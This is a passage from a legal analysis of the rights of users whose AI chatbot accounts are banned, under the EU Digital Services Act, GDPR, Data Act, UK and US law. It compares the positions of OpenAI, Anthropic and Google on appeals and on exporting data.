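| 21 | Access to an outside dispute body | Online platforms |
| 23 | Suspension, after a warning, of users who frequently provide manifestly illegal content | Online platforms |

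Article 14 requires a provider to describe its moderation tools and procedures in its terms, including any human review. The provider must also consider the user's fundamental rights when it enforces its rules. If refusing the freelance security tester's request would have prevented nearly all the harm, the tester could argue that a ban was disproportionate.

Article 17 is the provision of the EU's Digital Services Act most useful to a banned user. The provider must send its reasons by the time the ban takes effect, if it has the user's contact details. It must state the facts it relied on, any use of automation, the rule and why the information broke it, and the ways to challenge the decision. The explanation must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible" and allow the user to contest the ban effectively, so a notice that cites only "the terms" falls well short.

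Under Article 20, users have at least six months to complain. The platform must reverse a ban if the complaint shows that the user's information broke no rule, or that the user's conduct "does not warrant the measure taken". A user who broke a rule can therefore still win by showing that the penalty was too harsh.

The article's guarantee of human review means that appropriately qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform can't rely solely on automation. It does not require a person to decide every complaint from scratch, so software could probably prepare most answers if staff genuinely oversaw them. An instant refusal like the one a ChatGPT user described would still be hard to justify.

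Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets users take a dispute over a ban to a certified outside body. The body must issue a non-binding decision within 90 days, or within 180 in very complex cases. The platform pays the body's fees if the user wins, and the user pays little or nothing either way.

Article 23 requires platforms to suspend people who frequently provide manifestly illegal content, and to warn them first. It doesn't create a right to a warning before every ban, because platforms can still use other measures against other violations. When a platform applies the article, it must consider the share of a user's material that was illegal as well as the absolute number of illegal items. The same approach would help heavy users of AI models, who receive more false flags.

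### Whether a chatbot stores, publishes or searches

The European Union adopted the *Digital Services Act* (DSA) in October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the law's categories don't fit chatbots neatly. A single product can search the web, store conversations and publish what its users make. According to the DSA's recitals, the explanatory passages at its start, each set of rules applies only to the services within its scope when a product combines several. A banned user may therefore have strong rights under the DSA over one feature and none over another, even though the same ban ended access to both.

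#### Hosting private conversations

A hosting service stores information that a user provides, at the user's request. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT meets this definition because it stores users' inputs and the custom GPTs they build. Users can reopen old conversations and files, much as they can with an online storage service. It doesn't matter that a conversation is private, because a hosting service need not show the information to anyone else.

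The main counter-argument is that people use a chatbot to generate new text, and storage is only a by-product. The model's answers also come from the provider, not the user. This matters a great deal when courts decide who is liable for a harmful answer, but less when a provider bans someone over a prompt, because the user wrote the prompt and the provider stored it.

Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about ChatGPT's search function with a less convincing argument. It treats a chatbot as hosting when it stores feedback to personalise its results. Users ask ChatGPT to save their conversations, but it is harder to say that they ask it to store feedback about them.

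Article 17 probably covers a ban over a saved conversation. The case is weaker for a temporary chat that the user asked the provider not to keep, or for an API request that the provider keeps only to check for abuse, because the provider stores both for its own purposes.

#### Publishing to other users

The complaint rights in Articles 20 and 21 apply only to online platforms, meaning services that make a user's information available to a potentially unlimited number of people at that user's request. The recitals exclude email and private messaging, where the sender chooses a limited number of recipients. A private conversation with a chatbot reaches no other person, so it fits the definition even less.

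Some parts of AI products do fit. OpenAI's catalogue of custom GPTs makes users' creations available to strangers, and anyone can read its developer forum. Minor features that can't be used without the main service are exempt, but the catalogue may be too important to ChatGPT to qualify. A builder banned over a GPT in the catalogue therefore has a good claim to the full complaint procedure, and a much stronger one than someone banned over a private prompt.

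#### The positions of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's report for 2025 under the EU's Digital Services Act covers ChatGPT as a whole, not only its search function. OpenAI files it under Article 15, which binds all intermediaries, and Article 24, which mainly concerns platforms. It also tells users that they can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20. OpenAI has accepted platform duties for some of its activities, but the word "certain" leaves it unclear whether users can challenge a ban over a private chat under Article 20.

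Anthropic takes the narrower position that "some aspects" of Claude.ai fall within the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) and others do not, but it doesn't list either group. The clearest clue that it considers search covered is that it reports blocking web addresses through an outside search provider. It also mentions actions against accounts.

Anthropic promises to warn users who frequently provide manifestly illegal content, in wording that closely follows Article 23. Only platforms have that duty, so Anthropic apparently either accepts that some part of Claude is a platform or is following the rule as a precaution. In either case, the promise doesn't show that Anthropic would give an ordinary banned user the rights in Article 20.

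OpenAI may also fall short of Article 12, which requires every intermediary to offer users a way to contact it that does not rely solely on automated tools. OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists an AI chat as the company's official contact point for EU users, along with a telephone number. Whether this complies probably depends on whether users can reach a person through either of them.

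### Bans for location, payment or age

Even if a chatbot is a hosting service, Article 17 applies only when the provider acts because "the information provided by the recipient of the service" is illegal or breaks its terms. That clearly includes a ban for a forbidden prompt. It is much less clear whether Article 17 covers bans for living in an unsupported country, sharing a password or paying for five accounts with one card, because these reasons concern the user's conduct or circumstances.

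The narrower reading, that the duty applies only when the ban concerns information the user provided, is more persuasive, at least when the provider inferred the violation from a network address or a payment record. A banned user could point out that the duty applies "regardless of why or how" the provider imposed the restriction, but that phrase comes in a paragraph about when the duty applies and doesn't remove the condition that the ban must concern the user's information. Someone who entered a false country or date of birth at sign-up, however, has provided information that breaks the terms.

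OpenAI's report for 2024 fits the narrower reading because it counted only terminations for "content-related violations". Articles 14 and 20 contain similar limits, so the gap affects the fairness of the rules and the right to complain, as well as the right to be given reasons.

A person suspected of asking about weapons may therefore have a right to a detailed explanation, while an adult whom software misclassified as a child may not. Yet a reason would often help the adult more, because they could prove their age with a passport in minutes. The duty to explain also has an exception for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which the recitals connect with bots and fake accounts. A provider that mistakes a programmer running several agents for a spammer may wrongly conclude that it owes no explanation.

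### ChatGPT's designation as a search engine

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes the Commission's reasoning that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can answer prompts by searching the web, among other means. ChatGPT was the first generative AI service in the DSA's strictest tier, so Claude and the Gemini app remained outside it.

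The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI declared 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search features, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade publication. The figure rose to about 185.6 million for the six months to the end of September.

The best source for when the added DSA duties begin is the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, which allows four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027". Other sources give earlier dates. PPC Land gives the end of December, and MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) gives the end of November.

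Most of the new duties, such as risk assessments and audits, concern risks to society rather than individual disputes. Two smaller duties in Article 14 will help banned users more directly. OpenAI must publish a short summary of its terms, including the available remedies, and it must publish the terms in the official languages of every member state where it offers the service. Its DSA help page currently asks people to write in English.

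Designation as a very large search engine puts a service in the DSA's strictest tier, but it doesn't by itself give users the complaint rights in Articles 20 and 21. Those rights belong to users of online platforms, and a search engine doesn't become a platform by having many users. It may not even have to give a statement of reasons, which the DSA requires of hosting services, because *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), a legal analysis, notes that the law doesn't specify whether a search engine is a hosting service or a separate category. Lorente and Gardhouse propose treating search engines as hosting services and ChatGPT as a hybrid of search engine and platform.

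Commentators also disagree about how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Next Web cites a Politico report that the designation largely excludes the chatbot's conversations. On that view, asking ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election would fall under the DSA, but discussing whom to vote for might not.

In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that the decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They argue that OpenAI may have to assess the chat function as a "related system" of the search engine. If they are right, regulators could ask OpenAI about the risk of mass wrongful bans. That might lead to better procedures for everyone, but it wouldn't give an individual user the right to a decision on their own case.

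The WhatsApp precedent suggests how the Commission might treat a mixed service. The Commission designated WhatsApp in January 2026 because of Channels, a feature for broadcasting to the public, and counted only Channels users. A similar approach would apply the platform rules to OpenAI's public catalogue but not to private chats.

### Business users and unfair contract terms

The DSA leaves other EU laws in place, and two of them deal with termination more directly. The first, Regulation 2019/1150, protects businesses that sell to consumers through an online intermediary, such as a marketplace or an app store. The intermediary must give reasons when it suspends a business, and it must normally give 30 days' notice before it ends the whole service. The notice period doesn't apply if the business has repeatedly broken the terms or if the law requires faster action.

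Most organisations that lose an AI account fall outside this rule. Belo used Claude as a tool for its own staff and did not sell to consumers through it. The rule could apply to a shop that sells its products inside ChatGPT, if OpenAI helped arrange the sale and then banned the shop.

Even this limited protection may disappear, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation as part of its "Digital Omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Some provisions would remain for several years because other laws refer to them. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must approve the repeal before it can take effect.

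Directive 93/13, the EU law on unfair contract terms, protects consumers more broadly. A standard term doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance in the parties' rights and obligations to the consumer's detriment. The directive's list of terms that may be unfair includes terms that let a company end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice, unless there are serious grounds. It also includes terms that let a company keep money for services not yet supplied when it ends the contract at its own discretion.

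This casts doubt on a clause that lets a provider close an account without notice whenever it believes there was a breach. A credible suspicion of planned violence is a serious ground for acting at once, but a shared password probably isn't. But a court would examine the whole clause, and might accept it if the provider also offered a prompt and effective appeal.

The most relevant judgment is a July 2021 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice on Facebook's terms. Facebook had deleted two users' posts as hate speech and temporarily blocked their accounts. The court accepted that Facebook could forbid more than the law does, but held the terms invalid because they did not require Facebook to tell users in advance that it planned to block their accounts, explain why, and reconsider after letting them reply.

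A German user banned by an AI provider could rely on the same reasoning. It concerns the contract, so the provider's category under the DSA wouldn't matter. The provider would answer that the court was protecting speech on a large social network, not in a private chat. It could also note that the court allowed exceptions to the prior hearing in urgent cases.

Directive 93/13 protects only people acting outside their trade or profession, so it is unlikely to cover a freelance security tester who uses an AI model for work. The DSA protects companies and professionals as well as consumers.

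### The United Kingdom

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 also distinguishes between services by what they do. The regulator, Ofcom, said in a November 2024 open letter that the Act covers a generative AI tool if users can share its output or their own chatbots with other users, or if it searches several websites. A chatbot with none of these features may fall outside the Act's duties.

Services where users share content must let a user complain about a ban for content that the company considers illegal. They must also state in their terms that users can sue for breach of contract if they are banned in violation of those terms. Once Ofcom has placed the largest of these services in the Act's "Category 1", they must also ban users only in accordance with their terms. Search services have no equivalent duty to hear complaints about bans. A private ChatGPT user's position is therefore as uncertain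 in the UK as it is in the EU.

OpenAI nevertheless gives UK users a target time for reviews, which its general appeal pages lack. In its July 2026 statement *The UK Online Safety Act*, OpenAI says it aims to complete reviews of "reports, appeals and complaints" within 10 business days. Complex cases may take longer, and OpenAI contacts the user only if it needs or has more information. The target isn't binding, but it shows that OpenAI considers two weeks realistic for most reviews.

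UK consumers can also challenge unfair terms under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which follows the EU directive closely.

### The United States

American users have far fewer legal rights to a fair procedure. The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments forbid the government from taking a person's life, liberty or property without due process, but they don't bind private companies. The Supreme Court described a few exceptions in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), under which a company may count as part of the state if it performs a function that traditionally only governments performed, if the government compels its action, or if the two act jointly.

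In *Prager University v. Google* (2020), a federal appeals court held that a private company such as YouTube does not become a state actor by hosting speech on a service open to the public. An AI provider that enforces its own usage policy is in an even stronger position than YouTube. A banned user would have a better constitutional argument if a government agency had ordered the company to close that particular account.

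Texas and Florida passed laws in 2021 that require large social media companies to explain some of their moderation decisions. The Supreme Court sent challenges to both laws back to the lower courts in 2024. Even if the laws survive, they probably don't cover a private chatbot, because they target services where users post for one another.

#### Contracts and arbitration

The user's remaining recourse is the contract, which the provider wrote. OpenAI's terms allow it to close an account if it determines that the user broke the rules or that their use could cause harm. The user could argue that OpenAI has to make that decision honestly, since California law implies a duty of good faith into every contract. But this duty can't override a power that the contract expressly grants, and OpenAI wouldn't breach it by making an honest mistake.

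The user may also be unable to take the case to an ordinary court. OpenAI's US terms bar class actions and require individual arbitration for most disputes, which means a private arbitrator decides instead of a judge. Users can opt out within 30 days of opening an account, but few people consider a lawsuit that early. Small claims court remains available. Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms instead send disputes to the courts in San Francisco.

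Arbitration can be quicker than a lawsuit, but it is poorly suited to wrongful bans. Each user's loss is usually too small to justify hiring a lawyer. A faulty rule can affect thousands of people in the same way, and a class action could spread the cost of proving the fault among them. Arbitrators also rarely publish their decisions, so one user's success doesn't help other users.

#### Section 230

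Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 gives online services two further defences. One prevents courts from treating a service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The other protects good-faith decisions to restrict material that the service considers objectionable.

Courts have used the first defence to dismiss lawsuits over banned accounts. In *Murphy v. Twitter* (2021), a California appeals court rejected a journalist's claims for breach of contract and unfair competition after Twitter banned her for posts about transgender people. The court reasoned that Twitter acts as a publisher when it decides whose posts to carry.

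An AI provider would probably raise the same defence against a user banned over a prompt. The defence fits less well here, because the provider never published the prompt. It fits even less well if the provider banned the user over a payment card or a location, since that decision involved no judgment about content.

Section 230 can also fail to block claims based on a company's specific promises. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), a case about fraudulent advertisements, a federal appeals court allowed contract claims to proceed because they rested on commitments Meta had made to its users. A banned user could similarly sue a provider that promised in its contract to have a person review every appeal but used only software. Companies therefore have a legal reason to write that they "may" review appeals.

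None of these precedents involved an AI provider. The lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting concern a banned ChatGPT user, but the plaintiffs are victims and their families, who argue that OpenAI did too little after the ban.

#### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In February 2025 it asked the public how technology companies deny people access to their services because of their speech or affiliations. In its announcement, the FTC criticised confusing procedures that cut users off without an appeal. The inquiry created no new rules.

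The FTC alleged that Match Group, which owns dating services, locked paying customers out of their accounts after they disputed a charge with their bank and lost the dispute. In August 2025 Match agreed to pay $14 million to settle this and other allegations, and to stop retaliating in this way. The same principle could apply to an AI provider that bans subscribers for disputing a charge, but it would not obviously apply to one that bans a subscriber because it honestly mistook their activity for misuse.

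A provider could also deceive its customers by advertising human review that doesn't take place. But the FTC doesn't resolve individual complaints, and private citizens can't sue under the law it enforces.

### The same ban in Dublin and Denver

Suppose two freelance security testers, one in Dublin and one in Denver, pay OpenAI about €20 and $20 a month for ChatGPT. With a client's permission, each asks for code that exploits a flaw in the client's server. OpenAI closes both accounts and tells the testers only that they broke its policies. The testers then lose contracts worth €3,000 and $3,000.

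| | Dublin | Denver |
|---|---|---|
| Specific reasons | Required if OpenAI hosts the saved conversation | No general legal right |
| Internal appeal | Required by law only if the platform rules apply | Whatever OpenAI offers |
| Outside review | A non-binding dispute body, on the same condition | None before arbitration or court |
| Regulator | Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator | FTC or Colorado's attorney general |
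| Legal claim | Irish courts | Arbitration or small claims court |

The tester in Dublin should first ask for a statement of reasons under Article 17. If OpenAI cites the request for exploit code, the tester can send the client's written permission. If OpenAI refuses to explain, the tester can complain to Coimisiún na Meán. The regulator may investigate, but it won't order OpenAI to reopen the account simply because the tester is innocent.

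The Dublin tester can also ask a court for compensation under Article 54 of the DSA, which covers losses caused by a breach of the regulation. Proving the loss would be difficult, because the tester would have to show that a proper explanation would have led OpenAI to restore the account in time to save the contract. If OpenAI gave full reasons and followed every procedure but still reached the wrong conclusion, the DSA might provide no compensation.

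The tester in Denver can send the same permission through OpenAI's appeal form, and a careful reviewer might restore the account just as quickly. The difference appears if OpenAI refuses without explanation. Colorado's small claims courts hear cases worth up to $7,500, so the tester could claim the full $3,000 loss there. But OpenAI's terms cap its liability at the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the previous 12 months. At $20 a month, that is at most $240, even if the tester proves that the ban broke the contract.

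If OpenAI had instead closed both accounts because the testers paid with a card that it had linked to a reseller, the ban would not concern anything they wrote. That would make the Dublin tester's rights to reasons, to complain and to outside review doubtful. Consumer law wouldn't replace those rights for someone who uses ChatGPT for work. Apart from rights under data protection law, the Dublin tester would then be little better off than the one in Denver.

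## Contesting a ban and recovering data under data protection law

The security tester in Dublin has rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, whether OpenAI closed the account over a prompt or a payment card. The GDPR protects anyone whose personal data a company uses, whether a chatbot counts as a platform or a search engine. A banned user can use it to challenge a decision that software made alone and to get a copy of their data.

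### Bans decided by software alone

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that the article is a prohibition, so a company can break it even if nobody objects. Lawyers usually call the case SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved.

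Closing an account is clearly a decision, and it usually has a legal effect because it ends a contract. In their guidelines on Article 22, the EU's data protection authorities give the cancellation of a contract as an example of such an effect. A provider could reply that the article is meant for serious consequences and that a free account takes minutes to replace.

A suspension is harder to challenge because the contract continues, so the user has to show that losing access affected them about as seriously as a change in their legal position would. The tester could cite €3,000 of lost work, but someone who used a free chatbot twice a month would probably fail.

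Article 22 allows automated decisions only when they are necessary for a contract, when a law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented. A provider would probably rely on the contract and argue that people can't check every ban in advance. At ten minutes a case, reviewing the 11.4 million bans that Anthropic reported for the first half of 2026 would have taken 1.9 million hours, or about 2,000 people working full time for those six months. That argument is good for bans on bulk fake accounts but much weaker for bans on a rare ground such as suspected weapons research, where a small team could review every case first.

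Even when an exception applies, the user can give their side, contest the decision and demand that a person review it. Where Article 22 applies, a user banned by software is therefore entitled to human review before or after the ban. An appeal that software alone rejects would not meet this requirement.

Article 22 also restricts automated decisions based on sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or political opinions, which people often discuss with chatbots. A provider that automatically banned users over what they wrote about their mental health would need those users' explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest.

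### Whether a person really decided

A provider can avoid Article 22 by having a person make the decision, so a dispute may depend on what that person did. Four Uber drivers from the UK and Portugal raised this issue after Uber closed their accounts for alleged fraud. They sued in the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters.

The drivers lost at first. Uber said that its "Operational Risk team" made the decisions after software had flagged possible fraud, and the drivers did not contest this. EU Law Analysis (2021), a legal blog, explains that Dutch courts treat an uncontested statement in a civil case as proven.

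The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached a different result on 4 April 2023. Uber told the court that two employees had made each decision and that internal rules required them to look beyond the software's findings, according to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati. The court ruled for three of the drivers because Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the outcome, and there was no evidence that it had contacted these drivers or let them respond. The fourth driver lost because Uber had held an interview with that driver before closing the account.

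The court had no examples or figures showing that the review team in Kraków talked to drivers before deciding whether to make a ban permanent, according to WageIndicator's April 2023 summary of the case. An AI provider would therefore have to show what its reviewers examined and how they could change the result. An email saying that a specialised team had reviewed the account would not be enough.

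The share of flags that reviewers uphold is useful evidence, but it can't settle whether their review is meaningful. In the earlier worked example, reviewers checked about 109,000 flagged accounts and banned only about 13,000, so they clearly made a difference. If they had upheld 99% of the flags, they might have been approving them automatically, or the classifier might have been very accurate. A court would also need to know how long they spent on each case and whether they read the whole conversation.

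SCHUFA deals with a different arrangement, in which one company calculates a score and another acts on it. The credit agency argued that its customers made the decisions. The Court of Justice held that the score was a decision, because a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Otherwise, the law might not have required either company to explain the refusal, because the agency would not have made the decision and the bank did not know how the agency had calculated the score. The same reasoning could apply if an outside firm estimates a user's age and the AI provider almost always follows the estimate.

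In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions between 2018 and 2022, after complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have reviewed the decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026).

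Uber's fine covers temporary suspensions as well as permanent bans. CNIL, the French regulator that received the complaints, explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that both measures significantly affected drivers because they could no longer earn money through the app. Uber has appealed and says it has never automated a permanent deactivation, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*.

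### How far a chatbot ban resembles a driver's

AI providers close accounts much as Uber did. Software looks for signs of abuse, a team may confirm the result, and the user often gets a vague notice. Three of the four drivers in the Amsterdam case received messages without specific details of what they had done.

Losing an AI account is usually less serious than being deactivated as a driver. A deactivated driver loses income at once, while most chatbot users can open an account with a competitor the same day. The users most like the drivers are those who depend on a particular account for their work, such as a freelancer with a deadline or a developer whose product runs on the API. But Article 22 protects only individuals, so a company whose product stops working can't invoke it.

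Drivers also have a more specific protection that chatbot users lack. The EU's Platform Work Directive requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a platform worker's account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write this into national law.

The Uber cases are therefore good evidence of what counts as human review, but weaker evidence that a chatbot ban is serious enough to fall under Article 22. A user who paid for the account and lost work has the best chance of persuading a court that it is.

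### The right to an explanation

When Article 22 applies, the user can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15. The Court of Justice explained what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment, and the credit agency would not fully explain the assessment.

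The court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because she would not be able to understand it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

An AI provider could explain a ban in one or two sentences. For example, it could say that it banned the user because their payment card had also paid for a closed account, and that it would not have banned them without this link. That would give an honest user something specific to disprove.

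An explanation would also reveal the signal to a dishonest user. Uber argued in Amsterdam that an explanation would expose its anti-fraud methods. The appeal court rejected this argument, partly because it read the GDPR's exception for other people's rights as limiting only the right to a copy of the data, not the right to information about automated decisions. The Court of Justice was later more favourable to companies, allowing trade secrets to be weighed against the right to an explanation as well.

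If the company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the user can see. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as a confidential procedure. According to datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, the CJEU also held that the GDPR is incompatible with an Austrian law that generally denied access when a trade secret was at risk.

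People who win the right to an explanation may not get one quickly. In October 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay drivers €584,000 for not giving them the information they were owed, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023).

### Access and portability

Article 15 lets people obtain a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. The first copy is free, and they don't have to give a reason. Article 20, the right to data portability, covers less data but makes it easier to reuse. The company must supply it in a machine-readable format and send it directly to another provider if that is technically feasible.

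The right to portability covers only data that the user provided and that the company processes by automated means under a contract or with consent. According to the EU's data protection authorities, "provided" includes records of what the user did, such as a search history, but not conclusions that the company drew from them. The table shows how both rights apply to a typical chatbot account.

| Contents | Access (Article 15) | Portability (Article 20) |
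|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Yes, if they relate to the user | Yes, on the same condition |
| Uploaded files | Yes, for the user's own personal data | Yes, for the same data |
| Model replies | Yes, if they relate to the user | Doubtful, because the model wrote them |
| Saved memory | Yes | Yes for facts the user stated; doubtful for the model's inferences |
| Custom tools | Yes for any personal data in the instructions | Probably only for the same data, not the working tool |
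| Safety flags | Yes, subject to the limits below | No, because the provider produced them |

Model replies are the hardest to classify. In 2017 the Court of Justice ruled that an exam candidate's answers and the examiner's comments on them were the candidate's personal data, but the exam questions were not. A model's comments on someone's diary resemble the examiner's comments. An explanation of French verbs is more like an exam question, though a court could find that it reveals the user's interests.

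Once a provider uses a prompt to decide whether to ban someone, the user has a strong argument that the prompt has become information about them, even if it is technical and contains nothing personal.

Safety flags matter most for an appeal because they may show what the provider thinks the user did. A case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, is a useful precedent. The Amsterdam appeal court decided it on the same day as Uber's. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary, the drivers asked for the "fraud probability score" Ola had calculated for them, and the court treated calculating such scores as automated decision-making. A classifier's score for a chatbot user is much the same kind of information.

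Banned users keep both rights because the GDPR gives them to anyone whose data a company processes, whether or not they are still a customer, and storing data counts as processing it. The GDPR does not list a breach of the usage policy among the reasons for refusing a request.

### Limits on what a provider has to hand over

A provider may have to leave out information about other people. If it banned two accounts for sharing a card, it shouldn't give one user the other's name. It also can't return child sexual abuse material, since possessing or distributing it is a crime. But the GDPR's recitals say such concerns should not lead a company to refuse all information. Someone banned over one illegal image should still be able to get their tax records or a draft novel.

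Proof of identity protects the owner of a hijacked account, because the hijacker could otherwise request years of private conversations. A company may ask for more identification if it has reasonable doubts about who is making the request. Access to the email address on the account will often be enough, but not if the hijacker controls that address.

A company could delete the evidence before it answers a user's request for it. The GDPR allows up to three months to answer a complex request, while Google keeps Gemini API prompts for 55 days. To prevent this, a user who needs the data for a legal claim can invoke Article 18 and ask the company to keep it without using it for other purposes.

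Some users, including Zeppeli, want the provider to delete their data instead. But deletion can harm an appeal, because it may destroy the conversation that proves the user innocent. OpenAI's *Creating a new ChatGPT account after deletion* says a deleted account can't be restored, while a deactivated one has a separate recovery process. Anthropic shows banned users the export and delete options on the same screen as the appeal form, so an angry user could easily delete the account too soon.

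A deletion request may not remove everything. OpenAI deletes a user's data within 30 days of the account's deletion but may keep limited data longer where the law requires or permits it, according to OpenAI's *How to delete your account*. US law, for example, requires a company that reports child sexual abuse material to preserve the contents of the report for a year. A company may also need records to defend itself in court or to recognise a banned user who returns.

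Courts can also order providers to preserve data. In May 2025 a US court hearing the New York Times' copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order stopped applying to new data that September. None of these duties gives the provider a reason to refuse the user a copy, since it can send one and still preserve the original.

### Official export routes and what users report

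| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route after a ban | Log in and export from the screen with the appeal form | Privacy Portal, without signing in to ChatGPT | Sign in and download, if the option appears |
| Stated restrictions | Some data, depending on the violation | None specific to banned personal accounts | No download for some violations |
| Stated waiting time | "A small delay" | Up to 7 days | None |

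Anthropic has the clearest written policy for banned users. Anthropic tells them that they can all use the export tool without contacting the company. An earlier version of its help page, *How can I export my Claude data?*, limited exports to users "with active accounts". Anthropic doesn't specify which violations restrict an export or what a restricted export leaves out.

According to Anthropic's *Export your Claude data*, even an unrestricted export leaves out the original files the user uploaded, though it includes conversations, account data and voice recordings. A user whose only copy of a document is in Claude would need to request it separately under the GDPR. The download link expires after 24 hours and may work only once. If Anthropic emails the link because it has closed a personal account, the user can't run the export again and has to contact support before the data is deleted.

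ChatGPT users can export their data from the settings only if they can sign in to a working account. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* directs everyone else to the Privacy Portal. The exported file contains the chat history in JSON, a common machine-readable format, along with other account data.

Some banned users say the portal didn't work. *Pro 5x account deactivated on 2026/06/26* reports that the portal offered no export, stated that the account was deleted or deactivated, and referred the user to the help centre. Support then sent a general article about exports. In *Export chats from deactivated account*, another user says they contacted OpenAI's support staff, privacy team and data protection officer but did not recover their notes for a law exam.

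These reports come from the users themselves, and OpenAI may have sent the data later. OpenAI staff have also told a banned user on the forum to use the portal, so it is meant to cover such cases. The reports are reasonable evidence that the portal sometimes fails, but they don't show how often.

OpenAI's statistics can't show this either. In 2024, it received 1,633,986 access requests worldwide, denied 534 (about 1 in 3,000) and responded in under 72 hours on average, according to OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026). OpenAI doesn't give a separate figure for banned users, and the total might not include people whom the portal turned away before they could file a request.

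Google's written policy is the most restrictive. Google might not offer a data download if it disabled the account because of a legal request, hijacking or egregious content, such as child sexual abuse material. If an appeal fails and the user takes no further action, Google will consider deleting the account.

Refusing every file because of one violation would be hard to justify under the GDPR, particularly at Google, where an account may also hold email and family photographs. But the policy describes the download tool, and Google could still answer a formal request by other means. The restriction for hijacking makes sense while Google doesn't know who is asking, but it should end once the owner proves their identity.

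An exported archive doesn't restore the old service. Anthropic doesn't allow users to import it into another personal Claude account. A ChatGPT user can upload exported conversations to a new chat for the model to use as reference material, according to OpenAI's *Exporting data from a ChatGPT Edu workspace*. Users would still need to rebuild custom tools.

### Data in an organisation's account

An employee usually can't get work conversations directly from the AI provider because, under the GDPR, the employer normally decides how the data is used and the provider processes it on the employer's behalf. In *Data export not visible and privacy.chatgpt.com keeps cancelling my DL reqs*, OpenAI's staff told F0rkster that the Privacy Portal doesn't cover business accounts and that requests must go through the organisation's administrator.

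Anthropic lets members of its Team and Enterprise plans export their own chats only if an owner has turned this on. According to Anthropic's *Export your organization's data*, only the Primary Owner can export the whole organisation's data. This can fail when the provider bans everyone at once, including the administrators, as happened at the agricultural technology company.

Under the GDPR, the organisation has a better way to recover its data than the export button. Article 28 requires a provider that processes personal data for a customer to return or delete it when the service ends, whichever the customer chooses. This applies no matter who ended the contract. As soon as it learns of the ban, the organisation should tell the provider in writing that it wants the data returned, because a default deletion period in the contract may already have begun.

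Article 28 covers only personal data, so it doesn't cover everything a company might want back. A database of customer complaints contains personal data, but software code and designs for a machine part usually don't.

### The Data Act and the Digital Markets Act

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, fills part of this gap. It requires providers of "data processing services", which include many cloud services and online software, to help customers switch to a competitor. A model's API probably qualifies, and a chatbot may as well.

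The Act covers more than personal data. Customers can take inputs and outputs with them, except for material protected as a trade secret or by intellectual property rights. A customer has to give at most two months' notice. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move, after which the customer has at least another 30 days to retrieve data.

But this process starts when the customer asks to leave, and the Act doesn't clearly extend it to a customer whom the provider has already banned. The customer could argue that the lockout is an obstacle to switching, which the Act forbids. The provider could answer that it owes this help only to current customers, which seems a stronger argument if the contract has ended. A suspended organisation is better placed because it still has a contract and can give notice immediately.

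The Act also covers unfair terms between businesses. A term is presumed unfair if it prevents the weaker party from getting a copy of data it provided or generated, including within a reasonable period after the contract ends. Freelancers count as businesses, so this rule could help the security tester, whom the directive on unfair consumer terms probably doesn't cover. However, it protects only customers who tried to negotiate the term and failed, and few people try to negotiate the terms of a $20 plan.

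The Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology companies, is less useful. It requires these "gatekeepers" to provide free and continuous data portability, but only for the services named in their designation. Google's original designation in September 2023 covered eight services, including Search, YouTube and Android, but not Gemini. A person who loses a whole Google Account may therefore have a stronger right to their YouTube history than to their Gemini conversations. Google could also argue that a banned person is no longer a user of the service, although the GDPR would still apply.

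### Proposed EU changes and California law

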